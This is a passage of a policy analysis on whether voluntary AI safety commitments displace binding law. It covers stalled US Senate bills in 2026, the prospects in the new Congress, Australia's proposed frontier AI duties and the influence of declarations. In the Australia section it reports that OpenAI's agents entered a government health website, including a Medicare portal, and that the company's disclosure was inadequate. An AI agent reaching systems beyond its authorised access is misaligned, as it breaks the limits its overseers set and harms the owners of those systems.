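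### The Senate bill blocked on 29 September

The critics' best recent example of displacement is the failure of an AI safety bill on the day the White House accord was signed. That Tuesday, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who wants mandatory AI safety rules, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Warner's office said that the Republican senator Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

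But Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop, so the failure reveals little about how much support the bill had. It also came after two weeks of similar trouble:

- On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and President Trump as still opposed to regulation.
- On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut".
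- Later that day, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill by a fellow Republican, John Kennedy, that would have required a kill switch in advanced models. As Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) explains, Paul feared that an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software.
- In the early hours of 29 September, before the executives met for lunch at the White House, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate safety bill were at a standstill.

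Cruz may simply have wanted to protect his own bill from a competing one. Supporters of regulation were also divided. In an interview for Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner declined to back the Cruz–Klobuchar bill as a first step because too much of it dealt with reporting incidents after they happened.

The order of events doesn't rule out displacement either. Officials and companies had discussed an industry body since July, so some Republicans may have held back because they expected a voluntary scheme. The accord could also weaken a bill months after the signing. Better evidence would be a senator who had supported mandatory reviews citing the accord as a reason to drop them, or sponsors removing a duty from a bill because the accord already covered it.

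The same caution applies to the longer record. In August 2023, *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (Griffin, 2023) called the first White House commitments a handshake agreement that companies would probably break, and warned against repeating the mistakes of the early internet and social media. Griffin worked for Mozilla, a smaller technology company that had not taken part in the commitments, and she wanted a seat for "mission oriented corporations" as well as for civil society. More than three years later, Congress still has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, as we would expect if voluntary commitments displace binding law.

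Yet the companies had made the same promises to everyone, and the EU still adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed SB 53 in 2025. The promises alone cannot explain why Congress passed no comparable law. They may have had more influence in Washington, where the White House had negotiated them, but party divisions and Trump's opposition would have made a federal law difficult anyway.

### Congress after the elections

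Two months after the accord, support for federal legislation had grown. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many of those voters were probably thinking about local data centres rather than dangerous models. Still, the law firm found support in both parties for a compulsory risk management framework for frontier developers, which would again require them to do what most of the large ones say they already do.

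On 19 November the Democrat Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, which she had introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reports that the act would set a federal minimum for safeguards and generally let states enforce laws at least as protective. A federal minimum leaves California and Illinois free to require more, whereas a federal law that copies the companies' existing practice and overrides stricter state laws makes that practice the most that anyone can require.

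No federal law had followed by early December. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if all of them supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes most bills require. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Some future committee chairs were also resisting a special panel on AI because it might take over their work.

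Trump still encourages the industry to police itself, and he can now cite the accord he signed with six chief executives when he refuses a bill. Displacement could therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in September. However, the accord has not satisfied its critics in Congress. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as saying that the conduct of Jensen Huang, one of the signatories, showed why Congress had "an obligation to pass laws". She was speaking after a scandal over Huang's alleged affair with a suspected Chinese spy, so her complaint was more about national security than about how he had kept the accord.

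### Australia after an incident

Australia's government moved faster. On 10 November 2026, six weeks after the accord, it announced that it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
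- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply the expertise.

The government had a strong reason to act because OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On the day it announced the duties, it published the 18 recommendations of a rapid review and accepted them all. A parliamentary committee had also advised the prime minister by letter on 12 October, and each of the six duties reflects one of the committee's recommendations.

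OpenAI had made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and at Seoul, but Australia still planned a law. Such commitments might have satisfied officials in a year without a serious incident, but they were evidently not enough after a company's agents had entered a government system. Malhotra and colleagues' respondents read about voluntary programmes that had not just failed, so the results may not apply in the months after a serious incident.

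The proposed duties nevertheless resemble companies' earlier promises of safety frameworks and outside evaluation. The incident probably determined when Australia acted, while existing voluntary practice and foreign laws offered ideas about what to require. The demand for rapid notification is closer to a direct response to the incident.

So far the government has only announced this. It has not published a draft law, a starting date or a definition of a frontier AI company, and it still has to consult. Companies could weaken the duties during the consultation, for instance by narrowing the definition of a serious risk or restricting evaluators' access. The government is also exploring limits on how it may use what companies disclose about incidents. Such limits could lead companies to report more honestly, but they could also shield a company from the consequences of its negligence.

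### Have declarations changed any law?

By early December 2026, nine months after *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* was published, nobody had publicly identified a bill or recorded vote that cited it. Some proposals in Congress resemble its demands, including a ban on superintelligence. But the Future of Life Institute and others had campaigned for such a ban before the declaration, so the resemblance doesn't show that the text influenced anyone.

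In August 2018, about 19 months after the Asilomar conference, California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which company researchers had helped to write. The resolution had no legal force. A declaration that places few demands on companies is easier to endorse unanimously than one that would send executives to prison, so the vote doesn't prove that company participation makes a declaration more effective.

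The Bletchley Declaration had a more useful follow-up. The governments that signed it agreed to keep meeting, and at their next summit, in Seoul, the companies made the promise about safety frameworks that SB 53 later turned into a legal requirement. The coalition behind the Pro-Human declaration has neither the governments' standing to ask companies for such a promise nor California's power to enforce one, so its demands will become law only if legislators adopt them. Its best opportunity so far may be the new Congress, where members could write a principle such as independent safety testing into a bill with a regulator, a deadline and a penalty.
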